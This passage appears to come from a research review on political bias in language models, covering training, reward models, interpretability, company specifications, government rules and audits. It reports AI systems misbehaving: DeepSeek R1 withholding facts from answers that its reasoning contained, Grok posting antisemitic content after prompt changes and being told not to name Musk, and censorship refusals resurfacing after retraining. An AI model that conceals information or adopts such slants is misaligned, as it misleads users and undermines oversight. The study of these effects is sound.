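The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on both measures. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the training judge and the test judge worked from the same list of manipulative techniques, and the commercial models had no such training. Using different models as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, guards only against the quirks of one judge. Better evidence is that the score also rose from 82 to 98 percent on a test that Anthropic researchers had written with quite different prompts, which measures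 whether a model helps both sides equally.

An instruction alone did not have this effect. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published system prompt on even-handedness, their tone became more consistent, but their replies became less helpful by about the same amount.

The training also depends on what counts as the middle. Language models wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples, so if one side's examples were milder, the halfway point would favor that side. All 50 pairs come from American or Western politics. The test covers only single replies, so it would miss a model that adapts to a user's views over a long conversation.

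### Training on descriptions of a model

Developers can also train a model on descriptions of the character they want before training it on examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented documents about the good traits Gemini supposedly has, then used SFT on example conversations that displayed those traits.

The documents taught the model about the traits more effectively than the example conversations did. When asked to name three important values, the model tended to name those in the documents. But early versions that could recite the traits did not reliably show them in conversation. The example conversations changed the model's behavior more reliably, including in tests quite unlike the training examples. In some of these tests, a simulated user kept pressing the model to endorse delusions. In others, the model had to act on its own with software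 tools.

This is a reason not to judge a model's political positions by its description of its own values. A model could describe itself as even-handed because it was trained on text that describes it that way, and still write one-sided replies.

Training on the conversations also had side effects. The researchers once tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and it began asking even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable on its own, but too many of them showed the model asking for clarification. Ordinary DPO also went wrong. It made the rejected answers extremely improbable but did little to make the preferred ones more likely, which DPO's objective allows.

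### Political lean in reward models

A reward model can introduce a political lean that nobody intended. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

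Human raters' politics could explain that, so the team trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets of facts, including science questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and started from three sizes of the Pythia base model. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favored the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly. The lean was clearest on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements.

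The experiment can't show that left-leaning statements are more often true, because many of the statements express values, which a set of facts can't settle. Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. They removed the few political examples from the training data, and the lean remained. They also checked whether simple wording patterns, such as "not" appearing more often in both false and right-leaning statements, could produce it. A model given only sequences of three words showed a similar lean on one dataset, the facts written by language models, but not on the other three, leaving the cause unknown.

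One possible source of a model's positions is its base model. Developers usually build a reward model by training a language model further, so the reward model can inherit preferences from pre-training. Christian and colleagues compared the scores that ten reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, gave to every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement and freedom. The same difference appeared in the base models, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data.

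Pythia could have passed on a political lean in the same way, since Ceron and colleagues classified more documents in its pre-training corpus, the Pile, as left-leaning than as right-leaning. But this is still a guess, because Christian and colleagues did not measure party politics and Fulay and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require taking base models with different political leans and training a reward model from each on the same facts.

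*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the scores that seven public reward models gave to survey answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The closest match was with people from the South with less formal education, which would be surprising if reward models leaned left.

The choice of reward models probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. But Fulay and colleagues measured which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Elle measured which group's overall spread of answers was most similar to the reward model's. On Elle's measure, a reward model that gives every answer a similar score will match whichever group is most divided, whatever its politics. That might also be why groups with strong ideologies matched poorly in Elle's results.

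Fulay and colleagues scored isolated statements, whereas preference optimization compares whole replies, so their results don't show how much of a reward model's lean reaches a chatbot. *Value Drifts* found that the replies in common datasets rarely differed in stance. A reward model that slightly prefers one side can change little if the model being trained writes only balanced replies. It can have more effect if the model often argues for one side or the other, because training can then make replies on the preferred side steadily more common.

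## Looking inside the model: are earlier tendencies removed or held back?

Post-training that changes a model's answers may remove an earlier tendency or only keep it out of the replies. A tendency that remains could still affect answers in situations the training did not cover. Researchers look for such tendencies by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text, and by testing its associations indirectly.

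### Probes, features and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token.

A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property of a text, such as its author's political party, from the model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that best separate texts whose labels they already know. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information about the property, though the model may not use that information when it writes.

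A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into simpler patterns, called features. It learns thousands of features and reconstructs each set of activations from just a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Neither tool shows what causes the model's output. To test that, researchers use steering, in which they add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model is writing and check whether the text changes.

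### Partisan signals in Llama

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used all three methods to compare the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe came from Tam's earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), and used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Using the post-trained model's activations at layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64 percent of the tweets, partly because many weren't political.

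Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The post-trained model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07, so the narrowing doesn't come only from the most extreme prompt.

The text changed as well. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model began "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform". The base model also took a liberal position, writing that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", where the post-trained model wrote "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments. Both models gave similar advice on steak. In these examples, post-training seems to have suppressed a tendency to write in one partisan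 voice or another more than a single political lean.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to identify five features that respond to recognizable political content, such as attacks on President Biden. Some were occasionally active in the base model, but all five stayed at zero on all 84 prompts in the post-trained model.

The steering experiment tested two of the political features and three style-related features on 12 prompts. When Tam added the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke". Adding the same feature had little effect on the post-trained model, which still described the programs as "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text.

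### How far the partisan scores can be trusted

Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be read as left or right, because the probe was fitted to the post-trained version. Base activations may vary along the same direction for reasons unrelated to party. Even in the post-trained model, the score is a doubtful measure of political lean. That model's average was 0.169, well above the average Republican tweet's 0.080, even though its text was neutral. Tam traces 68 percent of that average to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets. More than half of the rest comes from a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republican tweets.

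Formatting may also explain some of the narrowing. The post-trained model restarted the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that it received each prompt as a user's message. If so, the same formatting would have surrounded every prompt and could have made the activations more alike, whatever the subject.

Supporting the claim that the structure is intact would require a probe trained on the base model, which the paper doesn't include. Some of its results suggest large internal changes. Across the 84 prompts, 706 different features were active in the base model and 244 in the post-trained one. On a typical prompt, the two versions shared 28 percent of their active features.

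The contrast in steering is also weaker than it first appears. Steering toward progressive advocacy made the base model call the diversity programs "a moral imperative", but it had called them "a good idea" even without steering. Among the published examples, only the anti-Biden steering clearly reverses the base model's stance. Tam had also found in the earlier paper that steering along the whole partisan direction changed the post-trained model's text and sometimes reversed its stance. "Weakened" would therefore fit both papers better than "severed", which is too strong.

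A model has to distinguish Republican from Democratic arguments to summarize a debate between the parties, so partisan information inside it isn't evidence of a hidden lean, and successful post-training would leave that information in place. The experiment is better evidence that post-training changed how one small model uses the information. Tam notes that other models and training methods could give different results, and suggests that other studies may find a left lean because they use forced-choice tests, which rule out a balanced reply.

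### Explicit and implicit bias

Psychologists have long distinguished explicit bias, which people express when asked for their opinions, from implicit bias, which appears in automatic associations. The Implicit Association Test measures the second kind by timing how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted it for language models. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each. The score is

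bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 labeled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the humanities and arts, and seven "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which gives a score of 1.

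On explicit bias tests, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98 percent of the time. Yet Bai and colleagues found biased associations across eight post-trained models for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models also tended to make stereotyped choices when assigning two people to two roles, such as having Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time.

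As with yes-or-no questions, a slight preference can produce an extreme score if the model always gives its more likely answer. Random answers make the score less extreme, which may be why small models tend to score lower. Bai and colleagues found more bias in larger models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which used the test on medical subjects, reports scores of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

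Bai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training hid the associations, left them unchanged or strengthened them. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked directly, the base model agreed with negative stereotypes about Black people 49.6 percent of the time, and the post-trained model did so 8.1 percent of the time. On the association test, the share of stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1 percent in the base model to 91.4 percent in the post-trained model. An unbiased model would score 50 percent.

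The rise may have little to do with hidden hostility. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the post-trained model's stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5 percent, below the unbiased level. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colors, the figure was 93.6 percent, almost the same as in the original test. Sun and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model reads the ambiguous words as colors, so its training against racial bias has no effect. If so, part of the score may reflect the symbolism of black and white in English rather than racial attitudes.

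Their internal measurements support this explanation. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the base model's activations for "black" and "white" were about equally compatible with race and color, while the post-trained model's were more compatible with color. When the researchers replaced the post-trained model's activations with ones from a phrase that was clearly about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Much of the bias remained, so the ambiguity is probably only part of the cause.

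Results for newer models are mixed. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
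| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The Claude comparison is cleaner because Apsel and Jones only switched reasoning on or off. Reasoning did not reduce the associations of neutral words such as "cause", which tends to appear near negative words. Claude's associations therefore still affect answers it gives without reasoning, but reasoning corrects many of the socially sensitive ones. Similarly, Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China mostly disappeared when it reasoned before choosing.

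### Judgments about dialect

Dialect offers another indirect test, because it can suggest a writer's race without naming it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in African American English and standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*). Some tweets were paired by meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and one beginning "I am so happy".

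To see the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the adjectives the models associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When race was explicit, the ratings rose from 0.22 to 1.05. Ratings of the adjectives associated with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be noise. The two models also differ in other ways, which could have contributed to the improvement.

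The dialect bias persists in much newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also less likely to call its writer hireable, by 30.5 points. Employers usually expect standard English in formal writing, which might explain some of the professionalism gap but is a poor reason to call someone unhireable.

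Names had the opposite effect. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the kind of bias that auditors find most easily. This is plausible, but the study didn't test base models, so it can't show which biases post-training changed.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against African American English was larger when the models were shown both versions together, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues had found more positive associations when race was explicit. The results don't necessarily conflict, because naming a dialect differs from naming a race,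 and a model could treat "African American English" as a label for incorrect English.

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared them side by side. The training changed the separate ratings it targeted without reliably changing the underlying judgment.

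Post-training may add to dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding by Mire and colleagues that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English. A model trained with such scores could learn to avoid the dialect, whether or not its base version did.

### Shallow or deep change

Several older studies suggest that post-training changes little inside the model. Tam cites Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A small change in those tokens can affect everything that follows. For example, an answer that begins "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform" will probably continue like an encyclopedia entry. Tam also cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO training against toxic language bypassed the model's ability to produce it but left that ability intact.

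*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Chopra trained copies of a small Gemma 3 model on separate tasks and compared each copy's activations before and after training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After training on refusals of harmful requests, the similarity in a late layer was still 0.980. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder to convert the same activations into features, and the similarity between the resulting features was only 0.707. After training on a logic task, the two figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

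Activations can be very similar overall and still differ in an important way. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second numbers have opposite signs. Comparing features may instead exaggerate a change, because a small change can switch a feature off completely and because the autoencoder learned its features from the original model.

Chopra also started from a model that had already been post-trained, and trained each copy on a single task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that such narrow training may be a poor guide to ordinary chat training. In its 33 test models, changes in activations on unrelated web text revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, but mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces.

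The Llama 3 comparison by Sun and colleagues is more relevant because it used models that had gone through Meta's full post-training. They found a difference in how the model represents words in the prompt, before the reply begins. That is a deeper change than a new opening phrase, but it doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues. Post-training could change how a model interprets a question and still affect its text most in the first few tokens, which then influence the rest.

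There is fairly strong evidence that post-trained models retain information about parties and groups. It is much less certain whether they also retain a political lean that post-training holds back, because none of these studies measured the same lean inside a model before and after post-training. Researchers could do this with the Allen Institute's open models by training separate probes on the base version and on copies saved after each later stage, then checking whether steering affects each copy's text equally.

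## What developers and governments say outputs should be

Developers write guidelines for how their models should treat contested questions, and some governments set their own rules. These documents are good evidence of what their writers intend but much weaker evidence of what a model does, because training can fail to produce the intended behavior.

### Company rules on contested questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version says that on a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the laws and the range of views without taking a stance. The exceptions are slavery and genocide, which the model should call wrong.

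One of OpenAI's examples is whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The approved answer gives public revenue and fairness as reasons for the increase, and lower investment and capital flight as reasons against it, without recommending either side. OpenAI says that when a question has several serious answers, the model should make the best case for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts.

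OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a divisive topic as a kind of agenda. In its example, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should not refuse to answer, or give a pleasant description of the square as a landmark that leaves out the 1989 massacre. OpenAI also wants the model to argue for one side if a user asks it to. A company that builds a product on the model can have it oppose affirmative action in every conversation, and OpenAI accepts that users of that product may not know this.

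OpenAI has revised the Model Spec more than once since then, including on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, describes objectivity as still a strong default. Users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like. That limit matters more now because the new version also explains how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to infer what a user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

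Anthropic's rules depend more on whether people agree about the question. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, says Claude should present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". By default, it should also use neutral terms, keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

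OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same answer from their models on income tax. They could differ on an issue like the death penalty, which most people reject in some countries and support in others. The answer from OpenAI's model would depend on whether the death penalty counts as a fundamental rights violation, and the answer from Anthropic's would depend on whose consensus it uses.

xAI puts its rules for Grok in the system prompt. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of one version, has Grok treat subjective views from the media and from users of X, the social network, as biased. Grok should make politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them well. If a political question forces a certain format or a partisan answer, Grok may ignore the restriction.

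This last instruction affects research, because a forced-choice test given to Grok through the app would partly measure whether Grok ignored the format, as it is allowed to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side, and the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers yes. The answer is a joke, but a researcher who recorded only the "yes" would count it as a political position.

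### From document to training data

A system prompt affects a model directly, but developers usually have to turn a long specification into training examples or ratings first. When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the document as a guide for researchers and for the people who write and rate training responses. If the guide favors two-sided answers to questions about tax, raters who follow it will choose those answers.

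According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including conversations where the document's principles matter, responses that follow them, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can therefore use it to produce both the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the comparisons for preference optimization.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's original version of the method. A model answered a prompt, criticized its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a reward model. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) used a related technique for safety rules. A model reasoned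 about a request with the relevant rules in its prompt, and a second model selected the best answers. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained a new model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall the rules without being shown them.

Anthropic has disclosed that it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is answering in a way that does not identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This rewards balance directly, as in the invented income tax example, but Anthropic hasn't published the training data or the size of the reward.

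Training a model to follow a rule can also change its behavior in situations the rule doesn't cover. Askell and colleagues worry that training Claude to always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might teach it that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Similarly, a rule to avoid one political topic could make a model evasive about others. Google DeepMind saw a milder case when Gemini, trained to ask users to clarify vague requests, began asking them to clarify simple sums.

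OpenAI wrote prompts to test how well its models follow the principles in the Spec. Early results showed a large improvement over its best model from the previous May, which OpenAI attributed mostly to better training, although the rules had also changed. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that current models don't fully reflect the October 2026 version and said it was exploring new training methods.

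### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok replies publicly to posts on X, so people notice quickly when its instructions change. PolitiFact describes three incidents in 2025. In February, users discovered that Grok's instructions kept it from naming Elon Musk, who runs xAI, in answers about who spreads misinformation. The programmer Willison quotes an xAI engineer who blamed an employee for changing the prompt without asking anyone.

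In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by Neowin, xAI said that on May 14 someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It tightened its review of prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts.

xAI made the July change deliberately. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and over the July 4 weekend xAI added the instructions to distrust media viewpoints and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a separate update to the code that prepared posts for the bot, saying the update had been active for about 16 hours. That code contained old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend politically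 correct people, and xAI said they had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. Willison found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts.

According to xAI, the language model itself had not changed, so the case is strong evidence that output shaping can alter a chatbot's politics within a day. It can't show which instruction was responsible, because the public prompt and the unpublished code both changed in the same week, and users' posts were also part of Grok's input. The case also shows a limit of voluntary disclosure, because anyone who studied only the published prompts would have missed the instructions that xAI blamed.

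The July 13 copy still contains the instruction on politically incorrect claims, with the added condition that the evidence be empirical "rather than anecdotal".

### China's content rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that companies or laboratories use only internally. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans output that incites subversion of state power or separatism, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity. It also bans output that promotes terrorism, is obscene, or contains false and harmful information, and requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits.

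Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it and correct the problem with measures such as further training of the model. Filtering the finished output may therefore not be enough.

A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these duties into tests. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under violations of core socialist values. A developer must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. The developer also needs three sets of test questions:

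| Test | Passing result |
|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

The third set includes questions about China's political system, history, culture and national heroes. A model that refuses everything about China therefore can't pass, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers on many of these subjects. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on this document and took effect on November 1, 2025.

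### Refusals and omissions in Chinese models

If developers follow these requirements, their models should refuse some questions and answer others in an approved way, so counting refusals would miss part of the effect. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, such as a refusal, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves out important facts. They asked 14 models from several regions about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some censorship in all the models, mostly suited to the developer's home audience, so censorship is not unique to Chinese models.

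Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 such questions to models from both countries. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

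This is probably because Chinese developers train their models to avoid these topics, or because the models learned from an already censored web. Waight and colleagues showed with state media that the second cause exists. But it should affect answers in Chinese much more than answers in English, and Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and American models remained when they asked in English. Missing text is also more likely to leave a model ignorant of a topic than to make it refuse to discuss it. Neither argument proves that developers trained the models to avoid these topics, since a Chinese developer could also filter the English training data, and inaccurate answers could come from either cause.

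Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but were missing or reworded in the answer. Gaps in the training data can't explain these omissions, because the model had already produced the information in its reasoning.

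The two causes are easiest to separate in a model that DeepSeek didn't train from the beginning. DeepSeek took a 70-billion-weight Llama model from the American company Meta and fine-tuned it on examples that R1 had helped to produce. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched the fine-tuned model for topics it would not discuss. They wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would go on to list forbidden topics, then fed the results back in to find more. The model often skipped its usual reasoning on these topics and gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

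Meta chose the original pre-training data, so a censored Chinese pre-training corpus can't be the main explanation. The behavior most likely came from the fine-tuning examples. This fits Google DeepMind's result that a model can pass its traits to another model by writing the answers used in the second model's supervised fine-tuning. It also fits the shift toward China that Bladon and Bent measured in Qwen, although favoring a country in a dispute is different from refusing to discuss its history.

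### Retraining DeepSeek R1

If post-training added these refusals, more post-training should be able to reduce them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. Its staff identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, trained a classifier to find user questions about them, and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages. They then trained R1 on factual answers with written reasoning. Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it now answered sensitive questions and still reasoned about as well as the original.

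Rager and colleagues independently tested the 70-billion-weight version. At normal precision, their search did not bring out refusals in line with the party's positions, which supports Perplexity's result. But some of these refusals came back when they tested a compressed copy, in which the weights are rounded to save memory.

Rounding adds no new political content, so the old tendency must have survived the retraining in some form. This is stronger evidence of a held-back tendency than the partisan signals Tam found in Llama, because the behavior itself returned. Cyberey and Evans (2025) report a similar result in *Steering the CensorShip*. They found a pattern in the activations of smaller models that suppressed reasoning about sensitive topics, and steering against it got the models to answer without retraining. Both results come from models trained on R1's output, and the full R1 may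 behave differently.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. The order was partly a response to an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

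Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, set out how agencies should apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add the principles to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages them to comply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, lists the guidance as in force from March 11, 2026 until December 11, 2027, when it lapses unless the budget office extends it.

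The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, but Vought leaves the example out when he restates the principle. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears in the guidance only in the order's title. Vought extends the guidance to image and voice generators where practicable.

Under the neutrality principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Read literally, the clause covers only intentional encoding, so a left lean that a model picked up from web text would not violate it. A deliberate correction might, depending on whether an agency considers balance an ideological judgment. The guidance sets no score that a model has to reach.

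Agencies must at least ask for a usage policy, a document such as a system card, resources for users and a way to report biased output. They may also ask about system prompts, filters, tests with matched political prompts, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. These requests cover most of the ways a slant can enter, and some of the answers would be useful to researchers if agencies published them.

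Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. The first objection seems right, since an agency can request a vendor's bias tests and methods but doesn't have to run its own tests. The second will weaken over time, because contracts must be amended before they are extended, and this will eventually apply to many of the older ones.

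The policy may influence models the government never buys, since developers tend to sell the same model to everyone. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that Anthropic changed Claude in response.

### Whether a model can be neutral

These rules assume that neutrality is at least roughly possible. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* that full neutrality is impossible. Someone has to choose the training data, the raters, the topics that count as political and the views that deserve a hearing, and there is no neutral way to make those choices. In an answer about income tax, even presenting two sides rather than four affects what a reader considers reasonable.

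Fisher and colleagues propose that developers can still approximate neutrality, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it can be a matter of degree. In a single reply, a model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views or disclose its own slant. A developer can also aim for consistent treatment across all of a model's replies. Society could instead rely on a variety of models with different leanings. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusals withhold information, for instance, and a variety of models helps little if everyone picks the one they already agree with.

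The argument against perfect neutrality seems correct, but models can still be made far more neutral. Phan and colleagues made a model treat opposing subjects much more alike without first deciding what neutrality is. Askell and colleagues take a similar position on ethics in general, conceding that their approach is "not fully neutral" and aiming for judgments that a wide range of people could accept.

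Others think balance is the wrong aim when the evidence favors one side. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading American newspapers covered climate change from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing. A chatbot that did the same would mislead its users while scoring well on a test of balance.

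OpenAI and xAI both say their models should follow the evidence on questions of fact, but they disagree about whom to trust. OpenAI wants its model to use reliable sources, while xAI wants its model to assume that subjective media viewpoints are biased, so the two models could still give different answers. Most political questions also involve value judgments that evidence can't settle.

A more basic objection is that a few companies shouldn't choose positions for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI partly agrees. It writes in the Model Spec that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and it lets users choose a viewpoint. But most users probably never change the default, so someone still has to choose it. Skipping post-training wouldn't avoid the choice, because base models already favor some views and the developer selected their training data.

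The public could write the rules instead, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained one model on the result and another on its own constitution. The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test, but the two models' answers to political survey questions reflected similar ideologies. Public input may still make the choice of rules more legitimate.

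## Testing chatbots that are in public use

Researchers and journalists audit chatbots by asking them many questions and comparing the replies with a standard. Audits show what chatbots actually write, while company guidelines describe the answers a developer wants. An audit measures the combined effect of first training, post-training and output shaping, so it rarely shows which of these caused a slant.

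Most of the audits below sent questions through an API, which is much easier than typing thousands of them into an app. They therefore tested post-trained models without the app's system prompt or its memory of a user's earlier conversations.

### Political quizzes

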